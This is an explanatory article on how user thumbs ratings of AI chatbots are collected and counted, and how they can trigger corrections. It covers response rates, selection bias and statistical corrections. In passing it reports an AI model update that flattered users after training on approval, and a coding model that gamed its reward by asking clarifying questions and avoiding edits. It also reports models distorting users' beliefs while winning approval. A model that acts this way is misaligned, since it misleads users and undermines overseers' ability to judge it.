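# User ratings as oversight of deployed AI: how votes are counted and when they lead to correction

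## How can a click on a rating button change an AI product?

OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini all place two small buttons under their answers, one for approval and one for disapproval. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) describes how the buttons worked in ChatGPT in May 2023. A thumbs-down opened a text box with a few checkboxes, and users who regenerated an answer could mark the new version as better, worse or the same. Companies use such votes to judge their models, decide what to release and train later versions. The votes also work as oversight only if enough negative ones lead the company to make a correction.

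A thumbs vote is *explicit feedback*, a judgement the user gives on purpose. *Implicit feedback* is a sign of satisfaction or dissatisfaction that the company infers from behaviour, such as when the user rephrases the question, complains in the next message, or leaves. Microsoft's design guidance for AI products makes the same distinction. Explicit feedback is easier to interpret but much scarcer. In the data behind *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of what software developers type to an AI assistant, users rated 0.6% of interactions, a share known as the *response rate*. With so few votes, the results depend heavily on who votes. *Selection bias* is the error that arises when the users who give ratings, or the interactions they rate, differ from the rest. Microsoft warns of one common form, in which users with moderate views don't give feedback.

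Several steps lie between the click and any change in the product. First, a user votes on an output from the system. An *aggregation rule*, such as a simple count, combines that vote with many others into one number. Someone compares the number with a *threshold*, the value it must cross before anyone acts. If the number crosses it, a person or a program takes a *corrective action*, which can range from rewriting one answer to retraining the model. A *trigger* is a threshold for which the company has chosen the action in advance.

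### Three uses of the same vote

A thumbs-down can be used as evidence about quality, as input to a trigger, or as a training target, and each use can fail in a different way.

A vote can serve as evidence of how good the product is. The company usually collects this evidence in an *A/B test*, in which it gives randomly chosen users one of two versions and compares the results. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes such tests on a small number of ChatGPT users, with staff looking at thumbs votes, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Because users are assigned at random, both versions get a similar mix of people, and a general reluctance to vote does little to distort the comparison. The users who vote may still differ from those who don't.

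A company can use votes as a trigger for action, but its decision whether to act can be wrong in two ways. Suppose that 10% of votes on a healthy product are thumbs-down, compared with 20% on a faulty version, and that the company acts whenever at least 15 of 100 votes are negative. If the votes are independent, the healthy product will reach that threshold by chance about 7% of the time, causing a *false alarm*. The faulty version will fall short of it about 8% of the time, causing a *miss*. Raising the threshold to 20 reduces false alarms to about 0.2% but increases misses to about 46%.

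Companies sometimes miss real problems that users report. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, describes a month when users complained, correctly, that the company's programming tool had got worse. Anthropic began looking into the reports in early March, but at first its engineers found them hard to tell apart from the normal variation in user feedback, and the company's own tests did not reproduce the problems.

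When a company uses votes as a training target, it adjusts the model to earn more approval instead of only measuring approval. Often it does this through a *reward model*, a second model that predicts how a person would rate an answer, so that training can continue on answers nobody has rated. In the standard method, as Cooper and Zafiroglu describe it, people compare two answers to the same prompt, an algorithm learns from the comparisons to predict human ratings, and the company tunes the chat model towards answers with high predicted ratings. OpenAI trained reward models on ChatGPT users' feedback on non-factual answers, combined with other labelled comparisons, and these reward models made GPT-4 less prone than GPT-3.5 to invent facts. But people also approve of flattery, so training on approval pushes a model towards that too. In April 2025 OpenAI used thumbs votes both as a reward signal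 for an update to its GPT-4o model and as part of the case for launching it, then withdrew the update within days because it flattered users too much.

### Corrective actions, from seconds to months

The fastest correction is a *rerun*, in which the system produces a new version of the output somebody disliked, without changing anyone else's answers. It takes as long as writing an answer. The user can trigger it by pressing a regenerate button, or an automatic rule can, as in systems that revise an AI-written note after people have voted on it.

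Human review is slower but has wider effects. According to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*, specially trained teams review feedback together with the conversation it came from to identify, address and report problems. The reviewers judge whether a complaint reflects a real fault, but someone else usually repairs it.

The next option is to change the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a company places ahead of every conversation. Product staff can do this in hours. OpenAI's GPT-4o update reached all users on a Friday, and the company pushed out new instructions late that Sunday. Anthropic added a line on April 16, 2026 that told Claude to keep its text short. Engineers investigating the complaints deleted prompt lines one at a time to see what each did, and one of their evaluations showed a 3% drop from that line. Anthropic removed it on April 20.

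A *rollback* restores the previous version of a model. The company that runs the model decides whether to do one. OpenAI's rollback took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable during the switch.

In a release block, the people who approve launches keep a new version from reaching most users until they are satisfied with it. In May 2025 OpenAI committed to blocking launches over faults such as hallucination, deception or a bad personality, even when the A/B tests look good. This lets staff overrule favourable votes, but it doesn't give unfavourable votes any more influence over launches.

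Retraining usually comes last. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, notes that most providers send users a new model only every few months. Cursor itself is an exception to this order. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a loop in which the company collects users' responses to its Composer model, converts them into reward signals, adjusts the model, tests it and releases it, all in about five hours. Engineers decide in advance what counts as a reward, and whether a new version goes out depends on the test results. The signals come more from what users do with the model's work than from rating buttons. In an A/B test of the method, the rate at which the model's edits stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

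These times leave out the decision to make a change, which is the slow part. On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default "effort", a setting for how long the model reasons before it answers. Users soon began to report that the tool felt less intelligent. The company tried start-up notices and a clearer selector, but most users stayed on the default, and on April 7, 34 days after the change, it restored the old setting. User feedback had also prompted the original cut. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said users had found the model was consuming too many tokens, the units of text that count towards their usage limits (Fortune, 2026).

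### Oversight or only a survey

Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, supply a usable test. Their framework, which they first set out in June 2025, has three parts:

- *Individual reporting*: people whom a system affects submit reports about specific experiences with it.
- *Aggregation for evaluation*: an administrator combines the reports over time into a detailed picture of how the system behaves.
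- *Evaluation-conditional action*: certain results, if the reports bear them out, lead the administrator to act.

A rating button collects users' reports, and a chart of weekly thumbs-down rates roughly aggregates them. If no result would lead anyone to act, the company is only surveying its users, which isn't enough for oversight.

Two American reporting systems show why all the parts are needed. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint about a bank to the bank concerned, which must respond, so individual customers get answers. Yet Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that grew out of the database, although academics who analysed the complaints together found troubling patterns. In the vaccine reporting system VAERS, by contrast, a single report of a side effect triggers no action. Officials investigate further when a side effect is reported more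 often than the baseline rate. A rerun is more like a bank complaint, because it can satisfy the person who clicked without teaching the company anything about the system.

The effect of a rating also depends on who administers the reporting mechanism. A thumbs button in a chat product is normally a first-party mechanism, in which the company collects reports about its own system. The company has the fullest information and can change the product directly, but it can just as easily ignore what it finds. A second party is an organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital that gathers clinicians' reports about an AI note-taking product. The hospital can't retrain the product, but it can issue guidance to its staff and press the developer for changes. Third parties, such as regulators or charities, have only the reports as evidence and must work through publicity or the law. Dai and colleagues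 found no full public reporting mechanism in mainstream use for AI.

Companies tend to have trouble acting on what they learn from evaluating their AI products. van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 people who build products on large language models. Seventeen collected user feedback, and 17 had trouble turning the results of their evaluations into improvements. One, who worked on case-management software, had asked colleagues what they would do about a poor score for "groundedness", a measure of whether answers rest on the customer's documents. The best reply was that they would monitor the trend, and nobody answered when asked whether bad scores would ever lead the team to withdraw the product. The sample is small, and the interviewees were describing evaluation in general, not thumbs votes in particular. But a team with no plan for a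 poor groundedness score probably has no plan for a week of poor thumbs ratings either.

A better example comes from Anthropic in spring 2026, when users reported problems, staff looked for a pattern, and the product changed. But Anthropic's account mentions no level of complaints that would have obliged the company to act, so users depended on someone there taking them seriously.

### One thumbs-down and the places it can get lost

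Suppose a baker asks a chatbot to scale a bread recipe from 4 loaves to 30, and the answer contains far too much salt.

A user may not notice a problem with an answer. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues interviewed 16 chatbot users for *Feedback by Design* (2026). Some admitted to giving answers a "gut check" or pasting them in unread when time was short. A user who does notice a problem will probably not vote. People in the study instead rephrased the request, started a new chat, tried a competing product or fixed the output themselves. Four of the five inexperienced users hadn't known they could give feedback.

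A user may not have a rating button. Anthropic's *Manage user feedback settings on Team and Enterprise plans* explains that an owner on either of these Claude plans can switch ratings off for the whole organisation. In the Playground, OpenAI's test page for developers, a thumbs-down button appears only if the account's owner has enabled it. Gemini users have to sign in before they can rate an answer.

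A baker who has shared a secret recipe with a chatbot might reasonably decide not to rate its answer, because a rating can let the company use the whole conversation. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* warns that the entire rated conversation may be used for training, even if the user has otherwise opted out. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company stores a rated conversation for up to five years and separates it from the user's ID before using it. But if the baker doesn't rate the answer, engineers may be less able to examine the conversation for faults. Willison's *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues* quotes the company's explanation of a run of faults in August and September 2025, which says that its privacy controls limit engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users have not reported as feedback.

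If a user votes down a long answer without giving a reason, the company learns only that something about it displeased her. One person interviewed by van der Maden and colleagues, who worked on legal research, complained that thumbs votes can't reveal which failure occurred. Google does not let people with school accounts, or work accounts with Gemini Advanced, add comments to a rating in the Gemini app. Some terms of service keep a vote from changing the product at all. In *What happens when you send feedback*, which covers Gemini Notebook, Google promises Workspace customers that human reviewers will not see their queries or the model's responses, and that it will not train on them, even when the customer votes.

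A user's vote is counted with all the others, so if the model gets salt wrong but little else, the overall thumbs-down rate hardly moves. Overlapping faults are also hard to tell apart. The complaints about Claude Code came from three separate changes that affected different users at different times, and together they looked like a general decline. Even when the rate rises, nobody may have set a threshold for acting on it, or the rise may fall short of that threshold.

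If the number crosses a threshold, someone has to find the cause, which could be the system prompt, the recipes the system retrieved, a setting or the model itself. One of the practitioners asked, "Which dials do I change?" Another said that when findings arrive late in development, the team ships anyway and promises to deal with the problem afterwards.

Even if the baker's vote is used in training, it can teach the wrong lesson. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward scheme did not penalise it for code it hadn't written. The share of responses containing edits fell steeply until the engineers noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward. A chatbot with the same problem would respond to every recipe question from the baker with a clarifying question, such as how salty she likes her bread,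 instead of giving her a recipe.

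## Who gives ratings, and what do other traces of satisfaction add?

Published response rates for AI products run from about 0.1% to about 6%, except where researchers asked users for feedback. Five teams have reported counts from systems in use. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the rate at which users of Meta's chatbot put a heart, or "love reaction", on a message. *Reading Between the Lines* covers nine weeks in 2025 and a random sample of 372 programmers who had used Cider Chat, an assistant in Google's internal code editor, more than ten times. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) covers Asta, which finds research papers and writes reports on them. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* describes a pilot in which physicians used a language model to work with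 patients' charts. The exception is *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026), a trial of an assistant for analysing genetic data in which the researchers asked participants for feedback after each completed analysis.

| Product | Feedback | Share that received it |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | Love reaction | About 0.1% of messages |
| Cider Chat | Thumbs vote | About 0.6% of turns (200 of 36,000) |
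| Cider Chat | Thumbs vote | About 2% of conversations (120 of 6,300) |
| Asta | Thumbs vote | Under 2% of reports |
| Hospital records pilot | Thumbs vote | 5.8% of the model's turns (47 of 815) |
| Genetics assistant | Feedback on request | 96 submissions for 111 conversations |

The two Cider Chat rows are based on the same clicks. Conversations averaged nearly six turns, so the rate more than triples when calculated per conversation. Anyone comparing two companies' response rates needs to know which unit each one uses.

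The effort involved also affects how often people give ratings. Meta AI's users have to press and hold a message before they can leave a heart. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) finds a similar obstacle in video recommendations, where "Do not recommend" and "Report" each take several steps. Of about 7,600 users, 60% had reported at most one in every 1,000 videos they saw, and only 4% had reported more than one in 100. Many people presumably just skip a video they dislike.

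The genetics trial shows that people who have agreed to give feedback will do so on nearly everything. The 86.5% figure is conservative, since a single analysis could spread over several conversations. But a small group of willing participants differs greatly from the general public, and a chatbot that asked for feedback after every answer would soon annoy people.

### Who votes, and on which conversations

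Logs record how many people vote but little about who they are. Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 and found that daily users were more likely than others to have given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. People who had used AI or data-science tools before ChatGPT were more likely to have written a comment. Both associations were weak. Of the 78 respondents who explained why they had never used the feedback features, about a third hadn't known the features existed. Those who wrote comments mostly wanted to help improve the system, and social or ethical worries were the least common of the listed motives.

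The survey can't be used to estimate a response rate. More than half of the people who used the thumbs buttons said they did so at least half the times they used ChatGPT, which is far more often than the logs in the table show. Cooper and Zafiroglu recruited partly through forums for keen users, and on a paid survey site they screened people with a question about submitting feedback. Respondents probably also overestimated how often they voted. Over three quarters of them were under 35 and 63% were men, but without knowing who used ChatGPT at the time, we can't tell whether voters are younger or more often male than other users.

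The evidence is better on which conversations attract votes. According to Han and colleagues, love reactions cluster in conversations where users bond with the AI, ask for recommendations or get help with personal writing, and people often use them to end a chat warmly. Users also tend not to react positively when the model refuses a request, even if it was right to refuse. In the hospital pilot, physicians used the model 73 times to draft sections of their notes and never gave feedback on that work.

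The largest set of thumbs votes with published results comes from Anthropic. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) sampled 563,612 rated interactions with Claude from October 2024 to November 2025, and users had approved of 79.8% of them. The physicians split almost evenly, with 25 votes up and 22 down. The balance of votes can differ between products, so a company can't use another product's ratio to judge its own.

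Claude's approval rate rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025. The product may have improved, but the mix of rated conversations also changed. Software development, the largest category, fell as a share, while subjects such as mental health and relationships grew. The researchers suggest that as models got better at basic tasks, users had fewer obvious failures to complain about, so other kinds of conversation would be over-represented among the votes. They could not separate this effect from changes in who was using Claude or in how the model behaved.

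They also ran an automated classifier over the rated conversations to find those in which Claude risked distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions, for instance by confirming a conspiracy theory or scripting a message to an ex-partner. These conversations had a higher approval rate than average, as did those in which users had visibly come to believe something false. Users can't use a thumbs vote to report harm they haven't noticed. Approval fell well below average only when Claude had distorted users' values or actions, and the signs of that often included regret.

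### What recommender systems learned about unrepresentative votes

These figures don't show how users who left no rating would have rated. Researchers who study recommender systems, the software that suggests songs or products, worked on this problem long before chatbots had rating buttons. In one case, they asked people to rate things they hadn't chosen themselves.

*Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2007) compared ratings that users of Yahoo!'s internet radio service gave to songs of their own choosing with ratings of songs picked at random. For the random set, 5,400 listeners each rated ten songs drawn from a pool of 1,000. These songs scored about a point lower on the five-point scale. Low marks dominated, and top marks, which were common among the voluntary ratings, were rare. About 65% of the listeners said that their opinion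 of a song affected whether they rated it.

Statisticians call such missing ratings *missing not at random*, meaning that the chance of getting a rating depends on what the rating would have been. Collecting more voluntary ratings doesn't reduce the resulting bias. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) tries to correct it statistically for language models. The Yahoo! result doesn't transfer directly to chatbots. Listeners mostly heard and rated music they expected to like, which pushed the scores up. Chatbot users can choose the question but not the answer, so the bias could go either way.

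Product reviews underrepresent moderate opinions. In *Overcoming the J-shaped Distribution of Product Reviews* (2009), Hu, Zhang and Pavlou describe the usual pattern on Amazon as many five-star reviews, a smaller group of one-star reviews and few in between. They argue that this happens because people buy what they expect to like, and buyers with moderate opinions don't bother to write reviews. When the researchers had a whole group of people rate the same product, whether they felt strongly or not, the scores clustered around the middle. In an earlier paper, *Can Online Reviews Reveal a Product's True Quality?* (2006), the same three found that 53% of the Amazon products they tested had two-peaked distributions. The average rating for such a product matches almost nobody's opinion. Missing moderate opinions are harder to spot with thumbs buttons, which have no middle option where a gap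 could show.

Voters can also influence one another. *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) reports an experiment on a news site where readers voted comments up or down and could see the running score. Of 101,281 new comments posted over five months, 4,049 chosen at random got one fake up-vote, 1,942 got one fake down-vote, and the rest got neither. A fake up-vote made the first reader 32% more likely to vote the comment up and raised its final score by 25% on average. The fake down-votes had no such lasting effect, because other readers tended to cancel them out with up-votes.

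Thumbs votes in a private chat don't have this problem, because users can't see each other's votes. It matters for AI outputs that many people see together with a score, such as an AI-written note under a public post. One early vote there can influence many later ones, so a threshold calculated as if the votes were independent will have the wrong false-alarm rate.

### Reading satisfaction from behaviour

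Implicit feedback avoids the low response rate of ratings because users produce it without meaning to. Asta's users clicked links in at least 15% of the reports from its paper-finding tool, but gave a thumbs vote on under 2% of reports. People who clicked links were more likely to come back than people who gave a thumbs-up. The click rate was 5.5% for reports that a language model had graded as high quality and 3.8% for those it had graded as poor. Clicks therefore carry some information about quality, but the gap is only 1.7 percentage points, so much of the clicking has other causes.

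A user's next message may reveal more about their satisfaction than a thumbs vote. *Reading Between the Lines*, a Google study, used a language model to score the mood of every message that programmers sent after the first one in a conversation. Pasted error logs registered as anger, so the model picked out the human-written part of each message and scored only that. About 7% of turns were negative and 1% positive, which together is 13 times the share that got a thumbs vote. Four out of five votes on Claude are positive, whereas Google's programmers wrote seven negative messages for every positive one. The products differ, but the gap also exists because someone with a bad answer has to write again to get a better one, while a satisfied user can leave.

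Two of the researchers checked 50 messages from each category by hand and agreed with the model on 85% of the negative ones, 75% of the neutral and 69% of the positive. That is decent for finding examples of frustration to look into, but weaker as a measurement. Three quarters of all turns were in the neutral group, and if a quarter of those expressed a mood, the method missed more than twice as many signals as it found. Only 32 messages had both a thumbs vote and a non-neutral mood score, so the comparison between the two rests on little data, although it is statistically significant. Programmers with a better average mood were slightly more likely to be using the tool a month later (a correlation of 0.15). The scores also reflect how people felt about an answer, and a correct answer can still annoy a programmer.

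Explicit and implicit signals sometimes agree. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sort messages into "Asking", where the user wants information or advice, and "Doing", where the user wants a piece of work produced. In a passage quoted by National Review, they report that Asking messages did better both in users' direct feedback and on a classifier that estimates satisfaction.

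Estimates of how common implicit feedback is depend heavily on what researchers count. Sharma and colleagues cite the WildFeedback dataset, in which just under 4% of about a million ChatGPT conversations contained feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found it much more often. They labelled 109 conversations by hand from two public collections: WildChat, where people used GPT models for free in exchange for sharing their logs, and LMSYS, where people came mainly to compare models. In the WildChat sample, 30 of 34 second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. Their definition includes rephrasing a request, pointing out an error and asking for something that was missing, so "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" counts as a complaint, though it could equally be the next step in the work.

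Counting feedback automatically adds more errors. When Liu and colleagues gave the same conversations to GPT-4o-mini, it found only 36% of the messages they had marked as feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged were not feedback.

Praise was the more misleading signal. In the LMSYS data, the requests that led to praise were of lower quality than average, and many came from users who were trying to get the model to do something harmful and praised it when it complied. A company that counted all praise as success would therefore count some safety failures as successes.

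Some newer work doesn't need the user to write anything. For *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), researchers recorded people's mouse movements and, through a webcam, their gaze while they read a model's answers. Models trained to produce answers likely to attract the mouse pointer got higher scores from human annotators. The participants had consented to the recording, but most people would presumably refuse to let a chatbot track their gaze, so collecting gaze data would bring back selection bias.

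### Does implicit feedback help a model improve?

What other traces of satisfaction add depends on the signal, and an obvious choice can backfire. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024) used 3.1 million messages from BlenderBot, an early chatbot. They trained classifiers to predict how a person would respond to each message, had the bot write 20 candidate replies, and chose the one with the best prediction. Choosing replies that were likely to get any answer raised the share of controversial messages from 17% to 24.5%, perhaps because provoked people write back, while choosing replies likely to get a joyful answer of at least five words lowered it to 8.5%. A company that treats leaving the chat as a sign of dissatisfaction may therefore end up rewarding provocative replies.

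Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of user complaints helps in training models. For each answer that users had complained about, they had GPT-4o-mini write two replacements, one that took the complaint into account and one from scratch, and then trained small models on the replacements. With Mistral-7B and the WildChat data, using the complaints raised the score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, from 5.77 to 6.32. On WildBench, which has longer and harder questions, it lowered the score from 51.7 to 31.8. One possible reason is that a model trained to infer unstated wishes follows explicit instructions less closely.

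Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the feedback is good and the grading is at fault. They had Gemini 3 Flash damage good answers to 500 hard questions in four ways, such as reversing cause and effect or deleting an essential detail. Gemini 3 Flash and a smaller model then each tried to repair the answers, with and without a user complaint. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the complaints for this test. The researchers repeated the test on 1,000 cases with complaints from real conversations. The table gives the share of problems fixed.

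| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted errors, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Inserted errors, Qwen3-8B (a much smaller model) | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real complaints, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

Next they picked out the cases where only the version written with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which version was better. On the real complaints, it chose the version that fixed the problem 34% of the time when Gemini 3 Flash had written the answers, and 54% of the time when Qwen3-8B had. Improvements in style seemed to sway its choices. Researchers often use a language model as the judge in such comparisons, so some may have dismissed feedback that worked.

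This probably explains only part of Liu and colleagues' disappointing result, because they used the same GPT-4 judge for both sets of questions, and the models trained with complaints mostly did better on the short ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also had models revise individual answers and did no training, so we don't know whether the benefit would survive training.

The paper's title overstates its results. Gemini 3 Flash fixed most of the inserted errors without help, and feedback helped it less than it helped the smaller model, so even stronger models may need feedback less. The model that inserted the errors also wrote the complaints about them, so the complaints were based on exact information about what was wrong, which real users often lack. For the real complaints, a language model judged whether each problem had been solved, and its judgments agreed only weakly with a human check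 (0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.81 for the inserted errors). The researchers also filtered out about half of the real feedback because it expressed a personal preference, such as wanting a pasta recipe to be vegan.

In one of their smaller tests, they told the models only that an answer was wrong, which is about as much as a bare thumbs-down conveys. Gemini 3 Flash's success rate rose by 3.4 percentage points and Qwen3-8B's by 10.3. When the complaint explained how to fix the error, the rates rose by 9.3 and 31.6 points, roughly three times as much. Users seem more willing to explain a complaint than a compliment. In the hospital pilot, 13 of the 22 thumbs-down votes came with a written comment, compared with 5 of the 25 thumbs-up votes.

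## What can be inferred about users who stay silent?

Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers in a day, and 8,000 of them satisfy the user. Satisfied users vote on 1% of the answers they get, while dissatisfied users, who have more reason to click, vote on 5%. The company receives 80 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down, so its dashboard shows 44% approval even though 80% of the answers satisfied the user.

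The size of this bias depends on three quantities: the share of answers that satisfy the user (q), the rate at which satisfied users vote (r₊) and the rate at which dissatisfied users vote (r₋). If everyone votes honestly, q·r₊ of all answers get a thumbs-up and (1 − q)·r₋ get a thumbs-down. Therefore:

share of votes that are positive = q·r₊ / (q·r₊ + (1 − q)·r₋)

In the example, this is 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.010), or 44%.

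Now suppose a much worse chatbot satisfies its users only 44% of the time, and satisfied and dissatisfied users vote at the same rate, 1.8%. Its good answers get 80 thumbs-up and its bad ones get 100 thumbs-down. These totals are the same as before, so the company can't tell from the votes which chatbot it has.

Statisticians call this an identification problem. The dashboard supplies two numbers, the thumbs-up rate and the thumbs-down rate, but there are three unknowns. The votes prove only that at least 80 answers satisfied someone and at least 100 did not, so q could be anything from 0.8% to 99%. One more fact would settle it, such as how much more often dissatisfied users vote than satisfied ones. The same 180 votes imply very different products depending on that ratio:

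| Dissatisfied users vote | Share of answers that satisfy the user |
|---|---|
| Half as often as satisfied users | 29% |
| Equally often | 44% |
| 2.5 times as often | 67% |
| 5 times as often | 80% |
| 10 times as often | 89% |

For real products, even the direction of the bias can be unclear. Users approved of 79.8% of the rated Claude interactions described earlier. The true approval rate would be about 91% if dissatisfied users voted 2.5 times as often as satisfied ones, but about 66% if satisfied users voted twice as often as dissatisfied ones.

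### Why more votes don't help

With 180 votes, the usual 95% margin of error around the 44% is about 7 points either way. If the chatbot gave ten million answers and received 180,000 votes, the margin would be 0.2 points. The true figure of 80% is far outside both ranges, so the extra votes would only make the company more confident in a wrong estimate.

*The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026), a study of polling in the 2024 US presidential election, gives the general rule. If the share of people who respond stays the same, the miss, measured in standard errors, grows with the square root of the number of responses. In the chatbot example, it grows from about 10 standard errors to about 300. In 2018, the statistician Meng named this the Big Data Paradox, in which more data makes people more confident in a wrong conclusion.

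*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) compares three surveys of Covid vaccination. The two largest reported far narrower margins of error than a smaller, traditional Axios–Ipsos poll, but their estimates were far more biased.

*Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) applies Meng's framework to a global Covid survey. The framework expresses the error as the product of three factors: the correlation between responding and the answer, a term that grows as the response rate falls, and how much answers vary. For the chatbot, these are −0.12 × 7.4 × 0.4, which gives the 36-point miss. The low response rate magnifies the effect of this small correlation. An estimate of q from the 180,000 votes is about as accurate as one from asking a single user at random.

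Voluntary votes are more useful for comparing versions. The ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down equals the ratio of satisfied to dissatisfied users multiplied by r₊/r₋, the ratio of their voting rates. If a new version satisfies users 70% of the time instead of 80%, and the voting rates don't change, the company gets 70 thumbs-up and 150 thumbs-down. The ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down falls by 42%, and so does the ratio of satisfied to dissatisfied users. An A/B test can therefore show which version satisfies users more often, but not how often either one does.

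Researchers who study the vaccine surveys disagree about how far to trust such comparisons. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to critics of the large surveys, argues that no single measure of data quality can show whether a survey is fit for tracking trends. Comparing votes on different versions of an AI product can mislead because a new version may change how readily people vote. If a friendlier model gets a larger share of its satisfied users to click thumbs-up, its approval rate will rise even if it satisfies no more people than before.

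### Weighting and post-stratification

Inverse-probability weighting corrects for uneven response rates by counting each vote as if it stood for several silent users. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) adapted the method to recommender systems. The company estimates the probability that each vote would arrive, then divides the vote by that probability. A thumbs-up with a 1% chance of arriving counts as 100 votes, and a thumbs-down with a 5% chance counts as 20. The 80 thumbs-up then represent 8,000 satisfied users and the 100 thumbs-down represent 2,000 dissatisfied ones, which gives the correct satisfaction rate of 80%.

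Weighting works only if every interaction has some chance of receiving a rating. If a business customer has switched off the rating buttons, weighting other people's votes can't make them represent its staff. Votes that were unlikely to be cast also add noise, because a single vote with a 0.1% chance of being cast counts as 1,000 interactions.

The bigger difficulty is that the probabilities have to be right, or at least better than assuming that everyone votes equally often. If the company believes that dissatisfied users vote 2.5% of the time, the weighted votes add up to 12,000 answers. There were only 10,000, so the company can tell that it made a mistake. But if it assumes 1.8% for everyone, the total is exactly 10,000, which doesn't reveal the mistake, and the estimate stays at 44%.

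Schnabel and colleagues describe two ways to estimate the probabilities. The first predicts them from what the company knows about users and items. It works only if, among similar users and items, the chance of a rating doesn't depend on what the rating would be. The second allows for that dependence but needs a small set of ratings of randomly chosen items. This set shows how common each rating really is, and comparing it with the voluntary ratings shows how likely users are to submit each one.

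They tested the second approach on the Yahoo! radio data, which has more than 300,000 voluntary song ratings. About 2,700 ratings of random songs were enough to estimate the probabilities. A model trained with the weights had an average squared error of 0.99 on the remaining random songs, compared with 1.89 for the same kind of model trained without them. In a smaller test, where 290 people rated coats in a mock online shop, they predicted the probabilities from facts such as shoppers' age and the type of coat. There, the weights reduced the error only from 1.20 to 1.09. The datasets differ too much for a clean comparison, but a small number of random ratings can evidently reduce the error a lot.

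*Post-stratification* divides users into groups, calculates the result for each group, and averages those results, weighted by the groups' true sizes. *How many federal employees are not satisfied?* (Auerbach, 2025) illustrates this with an imaginary workplace where half the staff are supervisors, but supervisors fill in 90% of the surveys. If 80% of supervisors and 20% of other staff are dissatisfied, the raw result is 74%. Weighting the two groups equally gives the correct figure of 50%.

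The correction works because the supervisors who respond resemble those who don't. A company could make the same correction by subject of conversation, so that programmers who vote a lot don't outweigh people asking about recipes. But if annoyed programmers vote more than contented ones, the result for programmers is wrong before the company averages across subjects.

Post-stratification can even increase the error. In another of Auerbach's imaginary workplaces, 50% of all staff are dissatisfied, as are 47% of respondents. Most supervisors are satisfied, but the dissatisfied ones are especially keen to respond, while dissatisfied staff in other roles are especially reluctant. The errors in the two groups nearly cancel out in the raw figure. After reweighting, they no longer do, and the estimate falls to 35%, an error five times as large.

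Auerbach's real case is a survey that the US government sends to more than 1.7 million employees each year. In 2022 a third of them responded, and 31% of those were not satisfied with their organisation. Post-stratifying by agency, age, sex, location and other characteristics raised the figure to 34%. Auerbach thinks the true figure is nearer 20%, because the share of dissatisfied people among each day's respondents fell from about 35% when the survey opened to 27% six weeks later. The share would fall like this if dissatisfied employees were twice as likely as others to respond on any given day, since fewer of them would be left to respond as time went on. That ratio stays steady throughout the survey if 20% of all employees are dissatisfied, but would have to drift for no obvious reason if 34% are.

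The argument assumes that the ratio changes only slowly, and no one knows the true figure to check it against. It also requires a fixed group of people who all receive the question at the same time. A company could use it for an emailed survey but not for a thumbs button, which has no closing date and no list of people who haven't responded.

### Assuming something about response rates

If the company can't measure how often satisfied and dissatisfied users vote, it can assume a plausible range. Bayesian statisticians call such an assumption a *prior* and update it with the data. Andrea Morandi and Mahesh Viswanathan of Cisco tested this approach in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (May 2026).

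They needed data in which they already knew how good every answer was, so they used UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts, each with four AI-written answers scored by GPT-4. They took 5,000 prompts and counted an answer as good if it scored at least 7 out of 10. Software sorted the prompts into 18 topics. After they discarded prompts that fitted no topic, 62.5% of the remaining answers were good.

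Next they hid the scores and simulated the voting. In each topic, good answers received a vote between 2% and 12% of the time. Bad answers received votes up to ten times as often, depending on the topic. Every simulated vote was accurate, so any error in the estimates came from who voted. The table shows how close each method came to the true figure of 62.5%.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
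|---|---|---|
| Plain average of votes | 26.2% | Not given |
| Weighting by topic | 37.9% | Not given |
| Bayesian model, equal voting rates for good and bad answers within a topic | 36.4% | 33.1–39.5% |
| Bayesian model, one pair of voting rates for all topics | 84.7% | 83.2–86.0% |
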